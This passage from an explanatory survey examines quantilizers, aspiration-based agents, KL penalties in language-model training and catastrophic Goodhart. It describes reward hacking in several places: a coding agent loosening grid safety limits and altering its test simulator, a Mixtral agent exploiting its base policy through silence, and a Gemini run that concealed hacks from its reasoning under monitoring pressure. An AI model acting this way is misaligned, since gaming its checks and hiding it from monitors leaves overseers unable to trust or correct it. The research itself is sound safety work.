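Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, which the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over the actions gives

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a) · c(a)

A q-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful. If a harmful action has a base probability of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at most 1 per cent of the time, whereas a maximiser that ranks it first always takes it.

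Suppose a careful estate agent is equally likely to use any of 1,000 plans for selling a house, which bring in from $10,010 to $20,000 in steps of $10. The plan that brings in the most involves hiding a fault in the roof, and it leads to a lawsuit that costs the owner $100,000. The machine has data on the prices but not on the lawsuit.

| Fraction q | Average price | Chance of the lawsuit | Average after the lawsuit's cost |
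|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | $15,005 | 0.1% | $14,905 |
| 0.5 | $17,505 | 0.2% | $17,305 |
| 0.1 | $19,505 | 1% | $18,505 |
| 0.01 | $19,955 | 10% | $9,955 |
| 0.001 (maximiser) | $20,000 | 100% | −$80,000 |

No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy, all the hidden harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. The probability of each action a can therefore be at most b(a)/q. An agent maximizes expected utility within these limits by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

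MIRI argues that this design can also avoid Armstrong's problem. If a careful person would hand the job to a maximiser once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is less optimistic because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. MIRI's argument works if the base policy rarely builds maximisers, but would fail for one modelled on programmers who write optimisation software every day.

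### Where the base policy comes from

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where anyone would get a distribution of actions as trustworthy as the heap. If a tenth of the base policy's plans are harmful and those plans rank highest, a 0.1-quantilizer always picks a harmful one.

The base policy also matters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), whose argument covers quantilizers. Suppose the base policy treats all outcomes alike, and nine in ten of them require the agent to first gain control of a lot of money. For most goals, most of the best tenth of outcomes will then require the money. A base policy copied from careful people would make such outcomes much rarer.

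The guarantee also assumes that the hidden effects of actions are losses, or at least that any hidden gains are limited, as Carey (2019) makes explicit in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Suppose one of the estate agent's 1,000 plans has a hidden loss of $1 million and another has a hidden gain of $1 million. The base policy looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer may keep the first plan and discard the second because it ranks plans by price alone. Carey proves that if hidden gains and losses can both be unlimited, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the base policy exactly.

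Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. The reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, an agent could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The third task was to drive a car out of a valley. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of human attempts and beat the maximisers on all three tasks.

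Quantilizers had less success against an agent that imitated all the human attempts. The strictest quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. This may be partly because they had too few examples, since a tenth of the 380 pinball games leaves only 38 to imitate. The results are fair evidence that quantilizing is safer than maximising a bad reward, but they don't show that it is usually better than plain imitation.

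### Many small choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. Suppose a machine makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the base policy answers each one at random. A 0.5-quantilizer always gives the higher-ranked answer, which makes that answer only twice as likely as under the base policy. But over all 20 decisions, the quantilizer produces the same sequence of answers in every run, while the base policy produces that sequence about once in a million runs. If the sequence does harm that no single answer would do, the expected harm from it is about a million times greater than under the base policy.

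The machine can avoid this by quantilizing the whole sequence as one choice, but its average reward is then lower. Suppose it picks two numbers between 0 and 1, its reward is their sum, and the base policy picks both at random. With q at one eighth, quantilizing each number separately gives an average reward of 0.94 per number and can make a harmful pair 64 times as likely as under the base policy. Quantilizing the pair as one choice gives 0.83 per number and makes a harmful pair at most 8 times as likely.

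Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to long sequences of decisions by assuming that the hidden cost is a penalty added to the reward at each step. When costs add up this way, making each choice separately keeps the original 1/q limit. The assumption is reasonable for a machine that might waste a little money each day, but not for one whose harmless-looking steps could combine into something dangerous.

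### How strict to be

The owner can't choose the best q from the table, because she doesn't know about the lawsuit. If the lawsuit cost her $1 million instead of $100,000, the 0.1-quantilizer would leave her with $9,505 on average, less than the $14,005 she would get from the base policy. A 0.5-quantilizer would be the best in the table, at $15,505. *Embedded Agency* warns that designers will be tempted to keep making the agent stricter, since the results they can see improve until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, for example, the average price rises all the way to the maximiser.

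*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information designers can communicate about the true reward, there is some proxy reward with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law. It shows that a flawed reward doesn't always do harm, but it doesn't establish how much to constrain the agent or whether the proxy a designer has chosen is a suitable one.

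Some critics object that a very strict quantilizer is little better than a maximiser restricted to short plans. Suppose we number a list of plans drawn at random from the base policy. If q is one in a million, about one plan in a million on the list will be good enough for the quantilizer to consider, and a maximiser can identify such a plan by its number in about 20 bits. Conversely, if the base policy writes plans as random strings of bits, every 20-bit plan has about a one in a million chance, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the best of them. Anyone who wouldn't trust a powerful maximiser to send a short message should be wary of such a quantilizer.

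This is a good reason to avoid tiny values of q, but a weak argument against q = 0.1, which corresponds to just 3.3 bits. The two agents match only if one of them gets some fixed number of extra bits, and that number could easily be larger than 3.3. The comparison is also about scores on the stated goal, and the quantilizer still has a limit on its expected hidden cost that the restricted maximiser lacks.

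### Aiming for a range

A threshold sets only a minimum, so another solution is to add a maximum. SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, gives the example of a system that manages the climate. Its operators would tell it to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, instead of having it maximise a formula that combines warming and GDP. Such a range is called an aspiration. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* notes that a satisficer could still maximise, while this agent aims for a particular expected result.

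Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for such agents. It requires a model of the environment and can handle several measures at once, such as the number of apples bought and the money spent. With one measure, it works roughly as follows:

1. For each state and action, work out the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still achieve.
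2. Choose a preferred action by any criterion, including safety.
3. If that action would take the expected total out of the range, mix it with another that pulls the total back.
4. Draw one of the two at random, set a new range for the steps that follow, and repeat.

Suppose the owner wants an expected price between $14,000 and $16,000. The agent prefers an auction because it could easily call one off, but an auction would bring in an expected $17,000 to $20,000, depending on what the agent does next. A private sale would bring in $10,000 to $13,000. The agent shifts its target range up to $17,000–$19,000 for the auction and down to $11,000–$13,000 for the private sale, then picks each option with probability one half. The two target ranges average to the owner's range of $14,000–$16,000.

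Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total will always fall within the range if the range is achievable to begin with. This guarantee depends on the model being right, and it doesn't rule out harm. A gamble with equal chances of $0 and $30,000 has an expected price of $15,000, which is within the range. Protection against harm has to come from the criteria in the second step. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total more predictable or stay close to a default policy, and avoiding states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, since that could also have unintended consequences, and prefer a Boltzmann rule that only makes safer actions more likely.

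An agent with this freedom has more room to be cautious than a maximiser. But Dima and colleagues offer the criteria as heuristics, and their numerical experiments measure how quickly part of the algorithm runs, not whether the agent avoids harm.

### The price in performance

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect satisficers and quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which would significantly reduce performance. It gives no measurements, and it acknowledges that researchers have not tested most such designs on frontier systems.

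Simple arithmetic supports this judgement for quantilizers on hard tasks, because the limit on harmful actions also applies to brilliant ones. If a careful person would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person finds it at most once in 100,000, even if the machine could otherwise find it every time. On easier tasks the loss can be small. The 0.1-quantilizer selling the house gives up only $495 of the $20,000 price, because a tenth of the estate agent's plans are nearly as good as the best. Quantilizers therefore suit jobs that people already do well fairly often, and are least useful for jobs where designers most want a machine to outperform people.

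DeepMind singles out one exception that has been tested, which is to use a shorter time horizon in training. An overseer rewards each step for seeming sensible, and later results don't affect the reward. A coding agent trained this way has no incentive to write easy tests so that its code will pass them later. The shorter horizon also reduces performance, since a crude version might produce agents that can't plan for the long term.

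Designers would also have to work out how to train a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, an advocate of risk-averse AI calls this an open problem. One simple method is to draw many actions from the base policy and pick at random from the best tenth, but if q is one in a million rather than one in ten, the machine needs at least a million draws for each choice.

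### Caution from pessimistic beliefs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead describes an agent that maximises expected reward almost all the time and is cautious because of what it believes. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could fall as low as −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, it expects little improvement from trying something new and believes that doing so could bring that loss.

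When the best average reward it can expect falls to −1 or below, the agent hands control to a mentor, which is a trusted person or program. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that rewards will drop to −L and stay there. Its expected reward is then at most

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

so it defers whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of disaster is enough.

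The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, to learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting such a spell falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause a simple kind of event, meaning one that a short computer program can recognise, before a mentor has caused it. The agent will therefore never cause a catastrophe of that kind if its mentors never do.

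The required L doubles with every bit added to the length of that program. For a 100-bit program, L must be about 10³⁰ times an unknown constant. Ebtekar and Cohen's limit on how often the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to L, so when L is that large, the limit no longer ensures that the agent will do much by itself. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent exactly, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

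This design needs only a mentor who can act safely when asked, not a probability for everything a careful person might do. But like the quantilizer, it relies on trusted behaviour and performs worse as a result. It can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve things its mentors never have.

### What remains of Simon's idea

Simon's chooser takes the first option that is good enough, and she needs no probabilities or overall ranking. A quantilizer, by contrast, has to rank a whole distribution of actions, or a large sample of it, by expected utility. When there is only one measure, the agent of Dima and colleagues works out the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals before it takes its first step. It therefore has the maximising policy but does not follow it. These designs keep Simon's idea that a chooser can settle for less than the best, but they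 assume the knowledge and computing power that he said real choosers lack.

His rule of raising the aspiration level when good options are easy to find could even make a machine more dangerous. A powerful machine would find good options easily, so it would keep raising its standard until only extreme plans met it. A designer who is worried about the reward has to set a fixed standard that the machine can't raise.

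## Limiting how hard an agent pursues a flawed reward

Instead of a threshold or a quantilizer, developers of language models have more often used a softer limit. They subtract from the model's reward a penalty that grows as its behaviour departs from a base policy, so the model behaves unusually only if the reward for doing so is large. This helps guard against small errors in the reward, but a large error can make a harmful action look so rewarding that the penalty is too small to prevent it.

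### When more pressure does harm

Suppose a machine orders lunch for the diner at the café. The soup, sandwich and curry are still worth 0, 1 and 2 to her. The machine's proxy reward is the score on the café's feedback form, which equals the dish's worth to her for these three dishes. The machine can also use an exploit, which is to order something she is allergic to, worth −10 to her, and fill in the form itself with a score of 10. The base policy does this once in 1,000 lunches, and its probabilities for the three dishes are 0.999 times their earlier values.

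The machine follows the same exponential rule as the diner did, with the proxy reward in place of utility.

| β | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 1.04 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.82 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 89% | 9.03 | −8.7 | 5.8 |

A small β helps the diner, because the machine mostly moves from soup to curry. But the exploit's probability grows faster than the curry's as β increases, since its multiplier is exp(10β) and the curry's is exp(2β). The proxy reward keeps rising with β, while the true value peaks near β = 0.2, and from about β = 0.33 the diner would be better off with the base policy.

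The best β depends on an exploit the designer doesn't know about. If the machine could enter a score of 20, the true value at β = 0.2 would be 0.34 instead of 0.76. The exponential rule responds to the size of the proxy reward, which the designer has reason to distrust. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a 0.1-quantilizer would take the exploit 1 per cent of the time, whatever score the machine entered, and order the curry the rest of the time, for an average true value of 1.88.

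Trained models show a similar rise and fall. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy that closely agreed with it on the base policy's usual behaviour. As training on the proxy moved the model further from the base policy, the real reward roughly followed an upside-down parabola.

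### The penalty in language-model training

In RLHF, the proxy reward is the score from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, and developers train the language model to maximise

E[R] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_ref)

where R is the score, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, which serves as the base policy. (Many training papers use the letter β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement in InstructGPT, a language model from 2022.

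The exponential rule again maximises this expression, but the reason for the penalty is different. For the diner, 1/β represented the effort of thinking, whereas the developer sets it because the reward may be wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward model always has some error, because its data are limited and people's judgements are biased, and that the penalty keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. If computing power were free, the developer would still have no reason to lower the penalty, and might have a reason to raise it, since a more thorough search finds more exploits. A better reward model would be a reason to lower it, even with the same computing power.

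Some developers also use a KL penalty to keep training stable. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a popular training method, samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of a task, and the model's errors increased as training went on. The penalty in those experiments measured the distance from the version of the model that had produced the latest answers, because old answers are a poor guide for a model that has changed a lot. This kind of penalty limits how quickly a model changes but does not keep it close to a trusted starting point.

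### How much a safe reward has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that developers would need an impractical amount of information to write a reward good enough to make a penalty unnecessary, if the agent is very capable and its reward depends only on outcomes.

They define a catastrophe as any result below a safety threshold that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of the best policy someone could choose without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the value the designer can expect when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what she wants. This value is much lower because the agent rearranges the world for a purpose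 that means nothing to her. A catastrophe is therefore worse than the result of a harmless, ignorant policy, but need not be the worst possible outcome.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch the reward to rule this out, but there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

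The theorem gives the least information that the proxy reward must contain about the true one if a perfect maximiser is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/α) · [ V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ]

Here V is the safety threshold and v is the lower baseline plus half a standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. α is the highest attainability of any outcome.

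The part in square brackets reflects how many bits it takes to point to a safe outcome. Dividing by α accounts for the outcomes that are impossible. The agent goes down its ranking until it reaches an outcome it can achieve. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being achievable, the agent will pass about a million outcomes, so the designer has to get a very long list right.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the part in brackets is 2.33 bits. If α is one in a million, the designer must supply about 2.3 million bits, or just under 300 kilobytes. That is a lot to collect from people's comparisons, which give at most one bit each, but it isn't prohibitive. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the requirement only about eightfold, so the argument works only if α is far smaller. At one in a trillion, the requirement is about 290 gigabytes, and at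 one in 10¹⁸ it is a million times that.

Such tiny values are plausible if an outcome is a complete record of what the agent will observe, down to each line in a log. But the theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that a blackout is bad in one possible future would then learn nothing about the reward of a future that differs by one log entry. Describing outcomes this finely makes the number of bits enormous, but it also makes independence less believable, because neighbouring outcomes are nearly the same.

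Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, but α becomes the attainability of a group. They argue that a group's attainability may be no higher than that of a single outcome, which is true if the world is deterministic and the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all impossible.

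The result is very different if some outcomes in a group can be achievable when others are not. Suppose a group has a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being achievable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four. Neither extreme is realistic, but an operator's ability to keep a grid running safely surely doesn't depend on whether one exact sequence of log entries is possible. The theorem is useful for identifying the quantities that matter, but it is weaker support for the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective that modern AI developers produce, because nobody has measured the attainability of the groups that a real reward model can recognise.

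### Why a little pressure can help

Under the same paper's Goldilocks' law, some intermediate pressure can beat doing nothing. The agent maximises the proxy reward minus a KL penalty, starting from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and so follows the exponential rule. The proof concerns what happens when β rises slightly above zero.

For any base policy, as β rises from 0, the true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy reward and the true value. This covariance is positive if actions that score above average on the proxy also tend to have above-average true value. In the café example it is 0.51, so raising β from 0 to 0.1 should add about 0.05 to the true value, which is close to the actual gain.

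Marklund and colleagues build their proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent random noise. Its covariance with the true reward is positive on average, even if the proxy contains arbitrarily little information. Optimizing the proxy by some small amount must then improve the true reward, as long as the policies the agent starts from differ in true reward.

A proxy that can be exploited may not behave this way. If the machine at the café could enter a score of 100, the covariance would be −0.45, and even the slightest pressure would make the diner worse off.

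Even when optimising a flawed reward a little helps, the designer has to find the point at which optimising it further does harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate this point in advance. Even a perfectly written objective would not produce a model that matches it perfectly, because models have limited capacity, learn from limited data and stop training before they reach the optimum. For example, a system trained to recognise insects in photographs may learn to look for leaves instead, and fail when an insect sits on something else. A written objective also never captures everything its author intended, so the gap between intention and behaviour has several sources that nobody can measure fully. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

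That is a good argument against trusting a calculation made before training. It is weaker against checking during training, since a developer can pause and ask people to judge the model's behaviour without using the reward model. Such checks would probably catch a slow decline in quality, but they could miss a rare exploit that soon becomes common, or one that people can't recognise. In the table, the exploit is still under 2 per cent at β = 0.3, where the true value has only just begun to fall.

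### When rare errors are enormous

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Suppose one exploit earns a proxy reward of 1,000 and the base policy uses it one time in a million, while another earns one million and the base policy uses it one time in a trillion. An agent that uses the first exploit 1 per cent of the time adds 10 to its average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Using the second exploit one time in 100,000 instead also adds 10, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

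If the pattern continues to ever larger errors, the agent can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying as close to the base policy as the designer requires. It behaves almost exactly as before, so the true value of its behaviour hardly improves. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here "catastrophic" means that optimisation achieves nothing useful, though using an exploit even once could also do serious harm.

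With a light tail, extreme errors are too rare for this to work. If an exploit with a proxy reward of 100 had a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, raising the average proxy reward by 10 would take almost 10 nats, and a more extreme exploit would not reduce that number. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The café example breaks the independence condition, because the machine's score is most wrong for the action that is worst for the diner. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably break it too.

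They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model were light-tailed, roughly following a normal distribution. Scores of random strings of tokens were light-tailed for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched for high-scoring strings, and the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the language model was so unlikely to write that string that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats from the model's original distribution, and would add only about 0.02 to the average reward. This is fair evidence that neither reward model gave enormous scores to strings the language model could produce with little divergence. However, both reward models were small, and future rewards may come from other sources, such as the results of an agent's actions in the world.

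A developer can rule out enormous errors by capping the reward. If the café counts every score above 2 as 2, the machine's average true value at β = 1 is 1.32 instead of −8.7. But the café has to know the highest score a lunch can truly deserve to set this cap, and the machine then earns no extra reward for finding a lunch better than the curry.

Another option is to change the penalty. According to Kwa and colleagues, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues found that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing the situations that the trained policy and the base policy reach. For example, one unusual turn can take a delivery robot into a room that the base policy never enters. A penalty on actions applies only at the turn, while a penalty on situations applies for as long as the robot is in the room.

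Comparing situations is not enough, because the heavy-tail problem affects KL divergence there too. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of p²/q over all possibilities, minus one, where p is the agent's probability and q is the base policy's. It is about 100 for both the exploit worth 1,000 and the one worth one million, so the agent gains nothing by switching to the rarer one. The chi-squared divergence can still fail if the tail is so heavy that the errors have infinite variance.

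### When the base policy is only an imitation

The penalty also relies on a trustworthy base policy. A language model's base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can stay close to this model without staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a person never takes a certain harmful action, but her imitator has too little data to rule it out and assigns it a probability of 1 per cent. The imitator is still very close to her, with a KL divergence of her behaviour from the imitator's of 0.01 nats. An agent that raises the action's probability to one half can have a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because she never takes the action.

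The problem is worst in new situations. Any theory of how a person behaves has a variant which predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and predicts that she will then do whatever earns the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that gives more weight to theories with shorter programs. If the variant takes 100 more bits to write than the original theory, it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight. An agent can then wait for the event and maximise its reward from then on, and its total divergence from the imitator will be at most about 100 bits, or 69 nats, however long it runs.

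More data about the person helps very little, because it rules out particular events as triggers but simple new events keep occurring, much as self-driving cars keep meeting road conditions missing from their data. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral.

One copy of Mixtral played a student, and the agent played the teacher. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Its base policy was also Mixtral, and its divergence from that policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, the base policy also predicted silence, so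 continuing it required almost no further divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent while a student talked to them. If so, the agent exploited a difference between the imitator and the people it imitated. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was easy to describe for reasons unrelated to its reward. But it suggests that developers should track the total divergence over a conversation, since the average per token can be small despite one large change at the start.

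Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the person assigns to it. Suppose that under one theory she orders the curry 60 per cent of the time and the sandwich 40 per cent. Under another, she orders the curry 50 per cent of the time and the sandwich 49 per cent, and uses the exploit 1 per cent. The cautious policy gives the curry 50 per cent, the sandwich 40 and the exploit zero, and the agent asks for help the remaining 10 per cent of the time. If the true theory is among those considered, an agent that stays close to this policy is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person's actual behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this policy for a large model.

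### What developers do now

In 2026, some researchers still use KL penalties to guard against a flawed reward. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, gives the penalty a weight of 0.1 to prevent over-optimisation. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a materials science model, uses one to prevent garbled language, formatting errors and "exploitative outputs". *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) both define GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a fixed base policy.

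Others leave out the KL penalty. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, gives GRPO without a KL term. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, removed the penalty because the two graphics processors available could not hold both the model and its frozen copy. The penalty can also be kept but made very weak. *Target Policy Optimization* gives it a weight of 0.001 on school mathematics problems. If a right answer earned 1 and the agent weighed that reward directly against the penalty, it would accept a KL divergence of up to 1,000 nats to get the answer right.

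GRPO also limits how much each training step can usefully change the model, but this doesn't replace the penalty, because small changes compound. If one step can raise an action's probability by 20 per cent, 38 such steps can take it from one in 1,000 to near certainty. These papers show that practice varies, but not what the largest developers do with their main models.

A penalty may still be needed when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, because agents can tamper with the checks. Reward hacking remains a problem for leading developers. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google's model in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detailed figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run, separate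 from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

Over that run, features of the answers that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without pressure on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The written reasoning was a useful sign of hacking until training targeted it. These figures show how an attempt to correct one flawed reward can create another, although they are not a test of KL penalties.

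Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep revising the reward while the agent works, by giving the agent feedback and letting it ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Designers would then have less to specify in advance, and the agent might lose less performance than it would under a fixed limit. This works only if designers can see what needs correcting, and they are least likely to notice hacks that go unmentioned in the model's output.

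## Whether human limits say how machines should be built

One argument for machines that settle for less than the highest reward starts from people. It has five steps:

1. People do not maximise expected utility.
2. Their shortcuts are a sensible response to limited time, memory, information and computing power.
3. Maximising expected utility is therefore the wrong standard for an agent with such limits.
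4. Machines have such limits too.
5. Machines therefore need not maximise.

### Where the argument falls short

The evidence for the first step is overwhelming, but the second is only partly true. In the experiments on planning and learning, people often adapted well to the limits they faced, but some did worse than those limits required. An engineer who modelled a machine on people would copy their mistakes along with their sensible shortcuts.

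The third step is ambiguous. It may mean that a limited agent shouldn't try to calculate the best action every time. Models that account for the time and effort of thinking support this claim.

The third step may instead mean that expected utility is the wrong measure of how well she chose. But the woman who took the $0-or-$12 gamble without working out its value was right only because doing so averaged $6 instead of $5.50, and both figures are expected utilities. Anyone who rejects the measure loses this defence of her shortcut and much of the support for the second step. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) likewise describes resource-rational agents as optimising, taking into account the resources that thinking uses.

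Followers of Simon or Gigerenzer can avoid this problem by comparing a shortcut with other rules instead of with an optimum that nobody can calculate. They would still advise an engineer to use the best rule available.

The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a machine should maximise within its limits. It gives engineers a reason not to demand perfect play from a chess program, but no reason to make a machine perform worse than it can. Suppose the owner hands the three-day sale of her house to a machine that knows the odds of each offer. Her threshold of $15,000 was a good rule for someone without those odds, but an ordinary computer can find the best policy almost instantly. The machine's limits do not justify using her threshold, which loses $510 on average. If she still wants the machine to take the first decent offer, she needs another reason, such as distrust of the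 highest bidders.

### Is reward enough?

People who favour maximising can accept all of this. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. They build on the bounded rationality literature and assume that an agent has limited machinery and must act in real time, since a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. In their hypothesis, "maximise reward" already means "as well as your limits allow", so evidence that people have limits doesn't count against the hypothesis.

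The best example Silver and colleagues give is AlphaZero, a program that earned +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate skills. Extending this result from a board game to every kind of intelligence is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues give no guarantee of how fast an agent would learn.

They also imagine an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and build a corporation. They use this example to argue that even a simple reward could produce general intelligence. A designer who wanted only a few pebbles might take it as a warning. The hypothesis is about how abilities arise, so it can be true even if many rewards are dangerous to maximise.

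In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that reward is a single number. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. A designer might want the third plan, but no weighted average of the two scores ranks it first, because one of the other plans always averages at least 5.

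She could get it by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is also a single number, so the example is an objection only to weighted averages. A harder case is a designer who wants the safest plan available and considers speed only to break ties. If both qualities can vary continuously, no single number can represent her priorities. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that agents should track several rewards separately, which would also let them adapt quickly when priorities change. They consider building general AI around one number unacceptably risky. But their agents still maximise, so this dispute is about what to maximise, and human limits have little bearing on it.

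### A critique that goes beyond limits

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case against expected utility. They argue that it fails as a description of how people choose, as a norm for how they should choose, and as a design for AI. Only part of their case depends on limited thinking.

Besides people's errors, the theory also fails to describe some of their preferences. Suppose a woman can stay in a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better without thinking them equally good. If she thought them equal, an extra $100 for moving should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments that have found incomplete preferences in real people. A utility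 function can't represent a gap, because it must score one option higher or both the same. A faster brain might not help her, since she lacks a common scale for freedom and security.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that machines inferring what people want should assume people are resource-rational, and so give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a snap decision. This use of research on human limits helps a machine interpret people, but it doesn't determine how the machine itself should choose.

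### Can a trader exploit an agent that doesn't maximise?

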